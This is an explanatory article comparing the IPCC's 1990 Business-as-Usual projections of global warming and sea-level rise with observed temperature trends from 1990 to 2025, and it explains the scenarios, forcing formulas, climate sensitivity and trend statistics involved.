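# How the IPCC's 1990 projections of warming and sea-level rise compare with observations

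## What is needed to compare a climate projection with what happened?

In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments, published its First Assessment Report, which projected global temperature and sea level to the year 2100. Its Business-as-Usual scenario assumed that the world took few or no steps to limit greenhouse gases. For that scenario, the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* gave best estimates of about 0.3°C of warming per decade (range 0.2 to 0.5°C) and about 6 cm of sea-level rise per decade (range 3 to 10 cm), averaged over the coming century. In the more than thirty years since, temperature and sea level have both risen more slowly than the best estimates, but at rates within the ranges.

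The accuracy of the IPCC's 1990 projections depends partly on what one counts as the forecast. The projections assumed a particular path of emissions, and actual emissions followed a somewhat different one. The ocean also warms slowly, which delays the effect of emissions on temperature, and natural variability adds a good deal of noise to measured temperatures.

### Who made the projections, and for whom

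The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC in 1988. According to the IPCC's account of its history, the UN General Assembly asked it that December, as its first task, to review the science of climate change, the social and economic impact, and possible responses, including elements for a future treaty. Three working groups divided the work. Working Group I covered the science, and its volume (here called the 1990 report) contains the projections of temperature and sea level.

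John Houghton of the British Meteorological Office chaired that group. In the foreword to the IPCC's *Climate Change* (1990), he counted 170 scientists from 25 countries who contributed in writing or at twelve workshops, and another 200 who reviewed the draft. Meadows, in a newspaper column on the report's release, put the number of writers at thirty-four. Only two of them, Warrick and Oerlemans, signed the chapter on sea level. The whole working group agreed the final wording of the summary at a meeting in Windsor in May 1990.

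Houghton hoped the volume would give the coming negotiations a firm scientific foundation. The IPCC's *Timeline* (2023) records that the General Assembly noted the findings that same year and decided to start work on a framework convention. The IPCC authors admitted that scientists were reluctant to pick a single value from a wide range, but they gave a best estimate, partly because policymakers wanted clear guidance. That is the estimate everyone now tests against observations.

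### Predictions and projections

A climate projection is conditional, unlike a prediction such as "It will be 0.9°C warmer in thirty years", which can be tested with temperature measurements alone. JRC's *Climate projection*, a glossary page that credits its definition to the IPCC, describes a projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of emissions or concentrations, based on assumptions "that may or may not be realized".

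Comparing a projection with measurements requires finding out how far the scenario's assumptions held and allowing for the difference. Business-as-Usual, for instance, assumed that only some countries would take part in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that destroy ozone and also warm the planet. If more countries join, that assumption fails, but measurements can still be used to test the projection. Requiring every assumption to hold would make all projections untestable, because no scenario ever comes true in full.

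Climate forecasts and projections also differ in their starting points, which affects what one can expect of them for a single year. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2022) point out in *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections* that a climate forecast in the technical sense starts from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere. It can therefore be used to try to predict the next El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so. A projection starts from an arbitrary state and follows only the outside influences on climate, so it gives no information about whether a particular year, such as 1998 or 2016, will be hot.

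The IPCC's 1990 report did not follow this terminology. Its summary introduces the warming estimates with "Based on current model results, we predict", followed immediately by "under the IPCC Business-as-Usual (Scenario A) emissions". The estimates were therefore conditional on that scenario, but a reader could understandably have taken "predict" to mean that warming of 0.3°C per decade was simply what would happen. Climate scientists remain divided over the words. In a survey by Bray and von Storch (2009), *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, about 29% of respondents associated projections with probable developments and about 20% associated predictions with merely possible ones, both contrary to the IPCC's guidelines.

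### From emissions to sea level

The IPCC calculated its projections of warming and sea-level rise in a series of steps, and an error in any step affects all the later ones. People emit greenhouse gases, which accumulate in the air. Carbon dioxide had risen from 280 parts per million before industrialisation to 353 in 1990. The IPCC calculated that if all human emissions of it had stopped that year, about half of the human-made increase would still have been there in 2100. The higher concentrations upset the planet's energy balance, and the surface warms in response. Warmer seawater expands and glaciers melt, so the sea rises.

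**Radiative forcing** is the change in the Earth's energy balance that an outside factor causes, in watts per square metre. The planet absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and over the long run radiates the same amount back to space. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air reduces this outgoing radiation by roughly 4 watts per square metre, and that reduction is the forcing. The forcing depends on the ratio of the new carbon dioxide concentration to the old one, so going from 280 to 560 parts per million adds about as much forcing as going from 560 to 1,120.

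**Equilibrium climate sensitivity** is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually brings, once the oceans have caught up. The 1990 report kept an older range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and chose 2.5°C as its best estimate. It estimated that the greenhouse gases added up to 1990 were equivalent to a 50% rise in carbon dioxide. Because each doubling brings the same warming, a 50% rise counts as 0.58 of a doubling (the base-2 logarithm of 1.5), so the world was already committed to about 0.58 × 2.5, or 1.5°C, of warming. Much of this would arrive only over decades or centuries.

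A test over thirty years needs a shorter-term measure than equilibrium sensitivity. The **transient climate response** (TCR) is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if it rises by 1% a year, which takes 70 years. *Chapter 1* of the IPCC's 2021 assessment, by Chen, Rojas and colleagues, defines it as a 20-year average around the time of doubling. The TCR is lower than the equilibrium figure because the ocean is still absorbing heat. The IPCC's 1990 report estimated that, under steadily growing forcing, about 80% of the committed warming has already appeared if the equilibrium sensitivity is 1.5°C, but only about 50% if it is 4.5°C, which gives 1.2°C and 2.25°C respectively. The high estimate is therefore three times the low one at equilibrium but less than twice as large at the time of doubling, so a few decades of temperatures test the transient response fairly well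 and the equilibrium sensitivity rather poorly.

**Aerosols** are fine airborne particles, many of them from the sulphur in coal and oil. Most kinds reflect sunlight, and they can also make clouds brighter, so on balance they cool the climate. If greenhouse gases add 1.0 watt per square metre and aerosols take away 0.3, the climate responds to the remaining 0.7. Particles in the lower atmosphere last only days, according to the IPCC's *Annex I* (2023), while those that volcanoes throw into the stratosphere can last for years. A country that cleans up its smoke therefore loses the cooling almost at once. In 1990 the IPCC knew that aerosols could reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, but judged both effects difficult to quantify. Its four emissions scenarios did not include sulphur.

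**Internal variability** is variation in the climate that occurs without external forcing. El Niño is the best-known example. If forced warming is 0.02°C a year, an El Niño year 0.2°C above the trend is as warm as an ordinary year a decade later, and a similarly cool year can offset a decade of warming.

### Anomalies, baselines and trends

Climatologists usually work with temperature anomalies, which are differences from the average of a reference period called the baseline, rather than with the Earth's actual temperature. An anomaly of 0.5°C can't be interpreted without knowing whether it is measured from 1951–80 or from 1990. To compare a projection with measurements, modellers must choose where the two sets of figures agree, and that choice moves the curves up or down relative to each other. Climate Lab Book's *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* illustrates this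 with projections from a later IPCC report, shown in one shade of grey relative to 1986–2005 and in another relative to 2006–2012.

A comparison of forecasts made in 1990 should normally start in 1990. Starting from pre-industrial times isn't wrong, but it answers a different question. Under Business-as-Usual, the IPCC's 1990 report projected that by 2025 the world would be about 1°C warmer than in 1990 and about 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. The calculation therefore included about 1°C of warming before 1990, whereas the same IPCC summary put observed warming over the previous hundred years at 0.3 to 0.6°C. A comparison that starts from pre-industrial times includes this excess of about half a degree, which was already present when the report was published, while one that starts in 1990 leaves it out.

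Even then, relying on a single starting year is risky. If that year happened to be 0.1°C warmer than the underlying trend, the warming over the next thirty years would appear too small by 0.1°C, or 0.03°C per decade. Chen and colleagues instead use the average of the first five years of each projection. A linear trend uses every year. It is the slope of the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared distances to all the points, so no single year at either end determines the result.

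A trend measured over part of a century can differ from the average for the whole century. The IPCC's 1990 report projected that sea level would rise about 20 cm by 2030 and 65 cm by the end of the 21st century. That is 5 cm per decade over the first forty years and more than 6 cm per decade afterwards. The headline rate of 6 cm per decade is the century's average, so it is higher than the rate the report projected for the years measured so far.

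Telling similar rates of warming apart takes decades of data. Suppose yearly temperatures scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation σ of 0.1°C, which is about right for the globe, and that the years are independent. The standard error of the slope over n years is then σ × √(12 / (n³ − n)). Twice that error, the usual rough margin, is 0.22°C per decade after ten years, 0.08 after twenty and 0.04 after thirty. Ten years of data therefore can't distinguish warming of 0.3°C per decade from 0.2, and can barely distinguish 0.2 from no warming at all. After thirty years, the difference between 0.3 and 0.2 is clear. The real margins are wider because warm years tend to follow warm years, but they shrink in much the same way as the record gets longer.

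Risbey and colleagues made the same point with a toy model, in which each year's temperature depended on the two years before it plus random noise, with steady warming of 0.02°C a year added on top. They simulated a twenty-year period a hundred times and treated one run as the observations. That run's trend over the full twenty years was close to the average trend of the hundred runs, but its trend over a decade or so could be zero or negative, depending on the start and end years.

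The apparent pause in warming from 1998 to 2012 is an example from the real climate. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* attributes it partly to internal variability, which largely reversed in later years, and partly to a bias introduced as buoys replaced ships in measuring sea surface temperature. Meteorologists traditionally define a climate by averaging over thirty years, which is also a sensible minimum to aim for when testing the 1990 projections, and the record has only recently become that long.

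### What a test can judge

If measured warming falls short of projected warming, the error may lie in the assumed forcing, in the modelled response to it, or in both, as Chen and colleagues note. Even if the projection matches the measurements, both parts may be wrong, because errors can cancel. For example, if the assumed forcing is 1.5 times the real forcing and the model produces two-thirds of the real warming per unit of forcing, the projected warming is exactly right (1.5 × 2/3 = 1).

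It helps to test three parts of a projection separately. One is the emission assumptions, which are a judgement about economies, technology and treaties. In 1990 they came from Working Group III, the group on policy responses. The test is to compare the assumed emissions with actual emissions, and a mismatch is not evidence against a climate model.

To test the physics, one replaces the projected forcing with the forcing that actually occurred and compares the resulting warming with observations. For 1990 to 2017, the report's forcing rose by 1.6 watts per square metre, against an observational estimate of 1.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that with the lower figure the projected warming agrees with the measurements. But forcing depends on concentrations, which depend on how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants take up as well as on how much people emit. In 1990 the available models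 turned the same Business-as-Usual emissions into increases in carbon dioxide that differed by almost a factor of two by 2070. Substituting the actual forcing therefore removes errors about carbon uptake from the comparison, along with errors about human behaviour.

The remaining comparison takes the projection of 0.3°C per decade as a minister would have read it in 1990 and sets it beside the observed warming, with no adjustments. For someone deciding at the time how high to build a sea wall, it hardly mattered which step in the projection was wrong. The IPCC described the range around the projection, 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade, as a subjective assessment of the uncertainty in the climate's response. The range left out uncertainty in the step from emissions to concentrations, so it did not allow for forcing turning out about 30% lower than projected.

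## What warming did the 1990 report project, and how was it calculated?

The figure of 0.3°C per decade came from a series of calculations by different groups. Working Group III supplied scenarios of future emissions, and carbon-cycle and chemistry modellers converted these into concentrations. A set of short formulas converted the concentrations into radiative forcing, and a very simplified model of the atmosphere and ocean converted the forcing into warming. The IPCC's *Climatic consequences of emissions*, an annex to the 1990 report, shows all of these steps.

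### The four scenarios

Working Group III asked the United States and the Netherlands to write the scenarios, which cover carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, CFCs, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides up to 2100. According to the IPCC, all four scenarios assume the same population, approaching 10.5 billion in the second half of the 21st century. Economic growth is also the same in all four, at 2 to 3% a year in the rich OECD countries and 3 to 5% in Eastern Europe and the developing world during the 1990s, and less after that. Only technology and environmental controls differ, and the scenario writers adjusted these to reach chosen targets.

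In Business-as-Usual (Scenario A), the world relies heavily on coal and uses energy only a little more efficiently. People keep clearing tropical forests until none are left, nobody controls methane and nitrous oxide from farming, and only some countries carry out the Montreal Protocol. When Working Group III added up national forecasts, total carbon dioxide and methane emissions for 2025 were 10 to 20% higher than in Business-as-Usual.

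In Scenario B, energy supply shifts from coal towards natural gas, efficiency improves greatly, deforestation is reversed and every country takes part in the Montreal Protocol. In Scenario C, energy supply shifts to renewables and nuclear power in the second half of the 21st century, CFCs are phased out and farming emits less. In Scenario D, the shift to renewables and nuclear power happens in the first half of the century, and carbon dioxide emissions fall to half their 1985 level by about 2050.

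| Scenario | Forcing in 2025, relative to 1765 (W/m²) | Forcing added 1990–2025 (W/m²) | Average warming per decade over the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Business-as-Usual) | 4.59 | 2.14 | about 0.3°C |
| B | 3.80 | 1.35 | about 0.2°C |
| C | 3.63 | 1.18 | just above 0.1°C |
| D | 3.52 | 1.07 | about 0.1°C |

By 2025, Scenario A has added twice as much forcing as D, while B, C and D are still close together. A test over thirty-odd years can therefore separate A from the other three, but can hardly separate those three from each other. The warming rates in the last column are averages over a century, and forcing does not grow steadily over that time. In D it rises by 1.07 watts per square metre in the 35 years to 2025 and by only 0.78 in the 75 years after that, so D should warm faster than its average at first. In A the growth of forcing speeds up after 2025, so A should start off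 slower than its average. The gap between the scenarios so far is therefore smaller than the gap between their century-average rates.

Working Group I added its own hypothetical cases to show how the climate responds to emissions. In one, emissions of every greenhouse gas stay at their 1990 level. The IPCC calculated that temperature would still rise by about 0.2°C per decade for the first few decades, the same as the century's average rate in Scenario B. Concentrations of carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and CFCs would keep rising under constant emissions because these gases leave the air slowly. Holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would have required an immediate cut in its emissions of more than 60%.

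### From emissions to concentrations

Several research groups ran models of the carbon cycle and atmospheric chemistry. For each gas in each scenario, the IPCC then chose one best estimate of the future concentration, usually the simple average of the models' results.

The scenarios began in 1985, but their emission figures did not always match the atmosphere measured that year. The nitrous oxide figures matched the measured concentration and its rate of increase only if the gas stayed in the air for 167 years, somewhat longer than chemists generally believed. Modellers who used a shorter lifetime had to add emissions to reproduce the measured increase. For methane, some groups ran the scenario unchanged and rescaled their results to match the 1985 measurements, while others added extra methane throughout the calculation. The groups also disagreed about the future amount of the hydroxyl radical,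 the short-lived molecule that removes methane from the air.

Carbon dioxide had the largest effect. The models disagreed by nearly a factor of two about how much it would increase by 2070, which led to a spread of about 50% in the added forcing. The next step used only the best estimate.

### From concentrations to forcing

For carbon dioxide, the IPCC used the formula

ΔF = 6.3 × ln(C / C₀)

where ΔF is the forcing in watts per square metre, C the new concentration and C₀ the old one. The logarithm reflects how the gas absorbs infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly at a wavelength of about 15 micrometres, and there the air is already so opaque that more of the gas makes hardly any difference. Extra molecules have their effect at the edges of this band, where some radiation still gets through. CFCs absorb at wavelengths where the air is otherwise fairly clear, so each added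 molecule counts about as much as the last and their forcing grows in proportion to their concentration. Methane and nitrous oxide fall in between, and the IPCC made their forcing depend on the square root of the concentration, with a correction because the two gases absorb some of the same radiation.

Carbon dioxide rose from 279 parts per million in 1765, the IPCC's pre-industrial starting year, to 354 in 1990. The formula gives a forcing of 6.3 × ln(354/279) = 1.50 watts per square metre for that rise, and the other gases brought the total to 2.45. Methane contributed 17% of the total directly and another 6% through the water vapour it forms in the stratosphere, while CFCs contributed 12% and nitrous oxide 4%. Under Business-as-Usual, the combined forcing would pass that of a doubling of carbon dioxide, 6.3 × ln 2 = 4.37 watts per square metre, shortly before 2025.

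Forcing had grown by 0.54 watts per square metre during the 1980s. Business-as-Usual (Scenario A) would nearly continue that trend, with forcing growing slightly faster, by an average of 0.61 per decade from 1990 to 2025. Scenario B required a marked slowdown, to an average of 0.39 per decade over the same period.

### Why the IPCC used a simple model

The best climate models of the time were general circulation models, which calculate winds, currents, temperature and moisture on a three-dimensional grid. To simulate gradual warming, they had to include a moving ocean as well as an atmosphere, and running one for every scenario would have been "prohibitively expensive", in the IPCC's words. *Time-Dependent Greenhouse-Gas-Induced Climate Change*, by Bretherton, Bryan and Woods, listed only three published global simulations with gradually increasing greenhouse gases, and only two of these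 included ocean currents that could change. The ocean grid had a spacing of about 500 km, far too coarse to represent the eddies that mix heat. In one of the two simulations, Stouffer and colleagues also had to add artificial flows of heat and moisture at the sea surface to stop the simulated climate from drifting, and Bretherton and colleagues called these adjustments "disconcertingly large".

The IPCC needed projections for four scenarios with three climate sensitivities each, plus the hypothetical cases, so it used a type of model that needed very little computing, the box-diffusion-upwelling model introduced by Hoffert and colleagues in 1980. This simple model could be compared with a complex one that Stouffer and colleagues had run with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year. When carbon dioxide had doubled after 70 years, the complex model had produced 58% of the eventual warming. The simple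 model, set to the same sensitivity of 4°C, produced 55%.

### How the simple model works

The model has one temperature for the whole surface of the Earth. Its ocean has a well-mixed upper layer, 70 metres deep, above a column of deeper water that reaches the sea floor. Heat moves down the column by diffusion, which represents the small-scale mixing in the real ocean. The water in the column rises by 4 metres a year and is replaced by surface water that sinks to the bottom in a small polar region and spreads out. In the IPCC's best-estimate runs, this sinking water warms as much as the surface elsewhere, so it carries additional heat into the deep ocean, where the heat stays for centuries.

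In its simplest form, the energy balance of the surface layer is

C × dT/dt = F − λT − D

Here T is the warming since 1765, C the heat capacity of the upper layer, F the forcing, and D the heat that passes into the deeper ocean. The term λT is the additional radiation a warmer Earth emits to space. At equilibrium the ocean takes up no more heat, so F = λT. λ is therefore the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by the climate sensitivity. For a sensitivity of 2.5°C, λ is 4.37 / 2.5, or 1.75 watts per square metre per degree of warming.

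To find D, the model follows the extra warmth θ at each depth z in the column:

∂θ/∂t = k × ∂²θ/∂z² + w × ∂θ/∂z

The first term on the right represents diffusion, with k = 0.63 square centimetres per second, and the second represents the slow rise of water at speed w. Modellers chose k so that the ratio k/w, which is a depth, would match the observed thickness of the thermocline, about 500 metres. The thermocline is the layer in which the ocean changes from warm surface water to cold deep water.

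Bretherton and colleagues pointed out that, under steadily growing forcing, both the radiation to space and the flow of heat into the ocean are roughly proportional to the warming so far. That permits a shortcut:

T ≈ F / (λ + κ)

where κ is the ocean's heat uptake per degree. Their test runs supply its value. After 70 years of steadily rising forcing, the model had realised 77% of the eventual warming with a sensitivity of 1.5°C and 52% with a sensitivity of 4.5°C. In the shortcut this share equals λ / (λ + κ), and both runs give a κ of about 0.9.

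With a sensitivity of 2.5°C, the sum λ + κ is 2.65. Forcing of 2.45 in 1990 then gives 0.9°C of warming since 1765, and the Business-as-Usual forcing of about 5.0 in 2030 gives 1.9°C. Both are close to the values the IPCC obtained from the full version of the simple model.

### Why a sensitivity of 2.5°C

The range of 1.5 to 4.5°C came from a 1979 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. *Equilibrium Climate Change*, by Mitchell, Manabe and colleagues, reviewed more than twenty newer simulations from nine modelling groups. The results ranged from 1.9 to 5.2°C, and most were between 3.5 and 4.5°C, which might suggest a best estimate of about 4°C.

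Mitchell and colleagues didn't trust this clustering, because many of the models shared the same crude treatment of clouds. When carbon dioxide doubled, models with fixed clouds warmed by 2 to 3°C, while those in which cloud cover changed with humidity but each cloud kept the same reflectivity warmed by 4 to 5°C. A few newer models also let the water and ice inside clouds change, and all warmed by less than 4°C. But in simpler experiments such changes sometimes increased the warming instead, so the upper limit stayed at 4.5°C.

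Two other arguments supported a sensitivity in the lower half of the range. One comes from the arithmetic used to calculate sensitivity. Researchers estimate the separate feedbacks (from water vapour, ice and clouds), add them up to get λ, and divide 4.37 by λ to get the sensitivity. Sensitivities of 1.5 and 4.5°C correspond to λ values of 2.9 and 0.97. A middling estimate of the feedbacks, with λ at the midpoint of 1.94, therefore gives a sensitivity of 2.3°C, which is below the 3°C midpoint of the range.

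The other argument was that the measured warming of 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous century seemed too small for a high sensitivity. Mitchell and colleagues warned that aerosols might have hidden part of the greenhouse warming. Greenhouse forcing rose by about 1.9 watts per square metre between 1900 and 1990. If nothing else was acting on the climate, the shortcut formula gives a sensitivity of only 1.3°C for warming of 0.45°C, the midpoint of the measured range. But Wigley had estimated in 1989 that sulphur emissions, by brightening clouds, had offset between 0.25 and 1.25 watts per square metre since 1900. The midpoint of his estimate raises the implied sensitivity to about 2.6°C, and the upper end to more than 7°C. The temperature record alone was therefore weak evidence about sensitivity while the effect of aerosols was unknown.

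Because scientists were reluctant to name a single number, Mitchell and colleagues offered 2.5°C only as a "best guess" for illustrating the scenarios. This was a reasonable compromise, but they were less confident in the figure than the phrase "best estimate" in the summary for policymakers might suggest.

### What the range of 0.2 to 0.5°C covers

The IPCC got the low and high estimates by rerunning the simple model with sensitivities of 1.5 and 4.5°C and everything else unchanged. By 2030, the low estimate is about 30% below the best estimate and the high estimate is about 50% above it. Applying these percentages to the best estimate of 0.3°C per decade gives 0.21 and 0.45°C per decade, which round to the published range.

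A climate sensitivity of 4.5°C is 80% higher than the best estimate but produces only about 50% more warming by 2030. This is because the warming depends on the sum λ + κ, and a higher sensitivity lowers λ but not κ, the ocean's heat uptake per degree of warming.

The steps before the last used only one path of emissions, one set of concentrations and one forcing. The IPCC stated that the range left out the uncertainty in turning emissions into concentrations, as well as greenhouse gas feedbacks, in which a warmer climate causes soils, wetlands and oceans to release more gas or absorb less. The range also left out uncertainty about the ocean, which mattered less. When modellers varied the ocean's diffusion rate between 0.5 and 2 square centimetres per second, the calculated warming to date changed by 8% at the lowest climate sensitivity and 18% at the highest.

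The IPCC also didn't say how likely the outcome was to fall within the range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. In its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2007) noted that it could not estimate in earlier reports the probability that climate sensitivity lay between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Readers in 1990 couldn't tell whether an outcome outside the warming range would have surprised the IPCC, which makes it harder to judge now whether the range was a good one.

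### What the calculation left out

The projected forcing consists of greenhouse gases only. The IPCC discussed several other influences and gave its reasons for leaving each of them out.

Aerosols were probably the most serious omission from the projections. Dark particles over bright ground can warm the climate, while pale particles over the sea can cool it, and measurements were too sparse to estimate the total direct effect worldwide. Aerosols also seemed to cool the climate through their effect on clouds. But many countries were already cutting sulphur emissions, and nobody knew whether the world total would rise or fall, so the IPCC could not say whether future changes in aerosols would slow the warming or add to it.

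The calculation left out ozone because models disagreed widely about its future and because its forcing depends heavily on altitude. Ozone in the lower atmosphere might have contributed about 10% of greenhouse forcing since pre-industrial times. Ozone loss in the lower stratosphere had the opposite effect and may have cancelled this contribution in the decades before the report, a balance the IPCC considered largely coincidental.

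Nobody can predict volcanic eruptions decades ahead. About five major ones had occurred in the previous century, and each may have cooled the globe by 0.1 to 0.2°C for a year or two. Averaged over a decade, one large eruption could produce a forcing of −0.2 to −0.4 watts per square metre, which is substantial compared with the 0.61 added per decade under Business-as-Usual. The IPCC said that a period of intense volcanic activity would be "plainly evident", so anyone checking the projections later could allow for it.

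The sun's output fell enough between 1980 and 1986 to cause a forcing of slightly less than 0.2 watts per square metre, probably the largest such change in a century. It then rose again with the 11-year sunspot cycle. The ocean responds too slowly for such short swings to have much effect on temperature, and the evidence for longer solar cycles was weak.

Of these gaps, the IPCC singled out the omission of greenhouse gas feedbacks, and because of it wrote that "climate change is likely to be greater than the estimates we have given".

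### Several forecasts in one report

The 1990 report contains several figures that could be read as its forecast, and they are not quite consistent, even for Business-as-Usual with the best-estimate sensitivity. The best known is 0.3°C per decade, an average over the next century. The summary gives a rise of about 1°C between 1990 and 2025. Bretherton and colleagues give 1.1°C (range 0.7 to 1.5°C) from 1990 to 2030. The IPCC used a global warming of 1.8°C between pre-industrial times and 2030 for its regional estimates.

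The last figure includes warming before 1990, which must be subtracted to get a rate since then. Bretherton and colleagues gave 2.0°C of warming from 1765 to 2030, of which 1.1°C came after 1990, so the model's warming up to 1990 was 0.9°C.

| Forecast for Business-as-Usual | Calculation | Rate per decade, 1990 to the 2020s | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3°C per decade over the next century | as stated | 0.30°C | 0.2–0.5°C |
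| About 1°C above 1990 by 2025 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0.29°C | none given |
| 1.1°C above 1990 by 2030 | 1.1 / 4 | 0.28°C | 0.18–0.38°C |
| 1.8°C above pre-industrial by 2030 | (1.8 − 0.9) / 4 | 0.23°C | 0.17–0.35°C |
| Shortcut formula with the IPCC's forcing to 2025 | (2.14 / 2.65) / 3.5 | 0.23°C | 0.16–0.33°C |

Over thirty years, the difference between the top and bottom of the table amounts to 0.2°C, roughly the size of a strong El Niño.

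Some of the disagreement comes from rounding. The summary puts warming since pre-industrial times at "about 2°C" in 2025, while the regional estimates put it lower, at 1.8°C, five years later. But Bretherton and colleagues also give two results for what seems to be the same calculation, 2.0°C by 2030 in their executive summary and 1.8°C, apparently for the same year, in the main text. They don't explain the difference. The shortcut formula gives 1.9°C, halfway between the two.

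The rest comes from the projected warming speeding up over time. Bretherton and colleagues projected 1.1°C of warming in the forty years after 1990 (0.28°C per decade) and a further 1.3°C in the next forty (0.33°C per decade). The average rate over the century is therefore slightly too high for the first few decades, as it is for sea level.

Subtracting the measured warming before 1990 instead of the modelled warming is a worse error. Taking 0.45°C from 1.8°C leaves 1.35°C for the next forty years, or 0.34°C per decade. That is faster than the best-estimate model ever warmed in that period, because the calculation counts the model's excess warming before 1990 as warming after 1990.

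The figure of 1.1°C by 2030 is the most suitable for a test that begins in 1990, because it starts in that year, covers about the right length of time and has its own range. The rate of 0.3°C per decade is what governments read and most people remember. It is also fair to test that rate, as long as readers know that it implies slightly more early warming than the IPCC's own model produced.

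## How much has the world warmed since 1990, compared with the projection?

From 1990 to 2025 the world warmed by about 0.24°C per decade, based on a linear fit to NASA's yearly temperatures. The best-known Business-as-Usual projection was 0.3°C per decade. The IPCC's model curve, which starts slowly and steepens, implies about 0.27°C per decade over the same 35 years. Observed warming was therefore about four-fifths of the best-known rate and nine-tenths of the modelled one. Many published tests of the projection date from around 2012, when the shortfall looked larger.

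### The temperature records

The four most widely used records of global temperature are HadCRUT5, from the British Met Office and the University of East Anglia; GISTEMP, from NASA; NOAAGlobalTemp, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration; and Berkeley Earth, from a non-profit research organisation of the same name in California. Each group combines air temperatures from weather stations with sea surface temperatures from ships and buoys, converts the readings to anomalies and averages them over the globe. The groups differ mainly in how they correct for changes in instruments and how they fill in regions with few measurements, such as the Arctic. They share much of the raw data, so their close agreement is good evidence that the processing is sound, but it wouldn't reveal an error in the shared measurements.

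Since 2023 an international team has also published a yearly update using the methods of the IPCC's 2021 assessment. In the fourth edition, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) averaged four datasets and found that the decade 2016–2025 was 1.26°C warmer than 1850–1900 (range 1.13 to 1.36°C). The year 2024 was 1.51°C warmer and 2025 was 1.39°C warmer, both ±0.13°C. Much of that uncertainty comes from the sparse measurements of the nineteenth century, so it doesn't affect estimates of warming since 1990.

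### Trends to four different end years

The IPCC's best estimate of 1.1°C is for 2030, so comparing it with observations over a shorter span requires the projected warming for that span. The opening chapter of the IPCC's 2013 assessment, *Introduction* (posted in 2017), has an appendix with values read off the 1990 report's chart at five-year intervals. The upper edge of the Business-as-Usual range reaches 0.72°C above 1990 by 2010, 1.34°C by 2025 and 1.58°C by 2030, so 46% of its forty-year warming occurs by 2010 and 85% by 2025. If the best estimate rises in the same proportions, it gives 0.50°C by 2010 and 0.93°C by 2025.

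The measured trends in this table are least-squares fits to NASA's yearly values. The margins are twice the standard error, widened because warm years tend to follow warm years.

| Period | Measured trend (°C per decade) | Best estimate, from the model curve | Low to high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2010 | 0.20 ± 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 |
| 1990–2017 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.16–0.35 |
| 1990–2020 | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.16–0.35 |
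| 1990–2025 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.17–0.36 |

The measured trend is below the best estimate in every row, though the gap shrinks from about a fifth to about a tenth. The statistical margin in every row includes the best estimate from the model curve but narrowly excludes the headline rate of 0.3°C per decade. The projection therefore appears too high when judged by the headline rate, but the curve can't be ruled out.

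### The eruption, the slowdown and the record heat

Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991 and cooled the world for about two years. In NASA's record, 1992 was 0.23°C cooler than 1990. A cold spell near the start of a period makes the fitted trend steeper. If the eruption cooled both 1992 and 1993 by 0.2°C, it raised the 1990–2010 trend by about 0.04°C per decade, but the 1990–2025 trend by less than 0.02°C per decade.

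The year 1990 was unusually hot, which makes the warming since then look smaller, especially when one year's temperature is simply subtracted from another's. NASA's figure for 2010 is only 0.27°C above its figure for 1990, whereas the line fitted to the same data rises by 0.40°C over those twenty years. The first number is about half of the projected 0.50°C, and the second is about four-fifths.

The slower warming of about 1998 to 2012 shows how much the choice of years can affect the trend in a single record. In *Why Curry, McIntyre, and Co. are Still Wrong about IPCC Climate Model* (2013), Skeptical Science contributor dana1981 compared those fifteen years with 1992–2006, when the world warmed faster than most models simulated. In NASA's current data, the trends are 0.13°C per decade for 1998–2012 and 0.29°C for 1992–2006, although the two periods share nine years. The earlier period starts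 when the Pinatubo eruption was still cooling the planet, and the later one starts in a year warmed by a very strong El Niño.

Tests of the projection in 2012 or 2013 therefore came when observed warming was low relative to it. Skeptical Science gave a trend of 0.15 ± 0.08°C per decade for 1990–2012, half the headline rate. Pielke (2013), in *global temperature trends and ipcc*, chose NASA's record because it was the warmest of four, and still found that observations through 2012 were cooler than the IPCC had predicted. NASA's current data give 0.18°C per decade for 1990–2012. Later corrections to sea temperatures probably explain part of the difference from Skeptical Science's figure.

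The heat of 2023 to 2025 raised the warming trend since 1990 from 0.21°C per decade (ending in 2022) to 0.24°C (ending in 2025). The unusual warmth of 2024 makes the projection look only slightly better. Forster and colleagues estimate that 2024 was 0.15°C warmer than human influence alone would have made it, but removing that excess lowers the trend to 2025 by less than 0.01°C per decade. 2025 is a much fairer end point than 1998 or 2012 would be, because they found it to be a "normal" year, very close to the estimated level of human-caused warming. The Pacific was in a weak La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and simulations gave about a one-in-four chance of such a temperature under those conditions.

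Over the last ten years, the world has warmed about as fast as the 1990 report projected. Forster and colleagues put the observed trend for 2016–2025 at 0.30°C per decade, of which human influence accounts for 0.27°C (range 0.2 to 0.4°C). The report's best-estimate curve rises by about 0.30°C between 2015 and 2025. The match is partly a coincidence, because falling aerosol pollution, which the 1990 calculation left out, caused much of the recent speed-up.

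### Was the world 1°C warmer by 2025?

The IPCC's 1990 summary projected that by 2025 the temperature would be "about 1°C above the present value". In NASA's record, 2025 was 0.74°C warmer than 1990. Averages over several years are more reliable than single years, and the average for 2021–2025 was 0.75°C higher than the average for 1986–1990, 35 years earlier. The fitted line rises by 0.83°C between 1990 and 2025. It starts lower than the 1986–1990 average, largely because of the cool years after the Pinatubo eruption.

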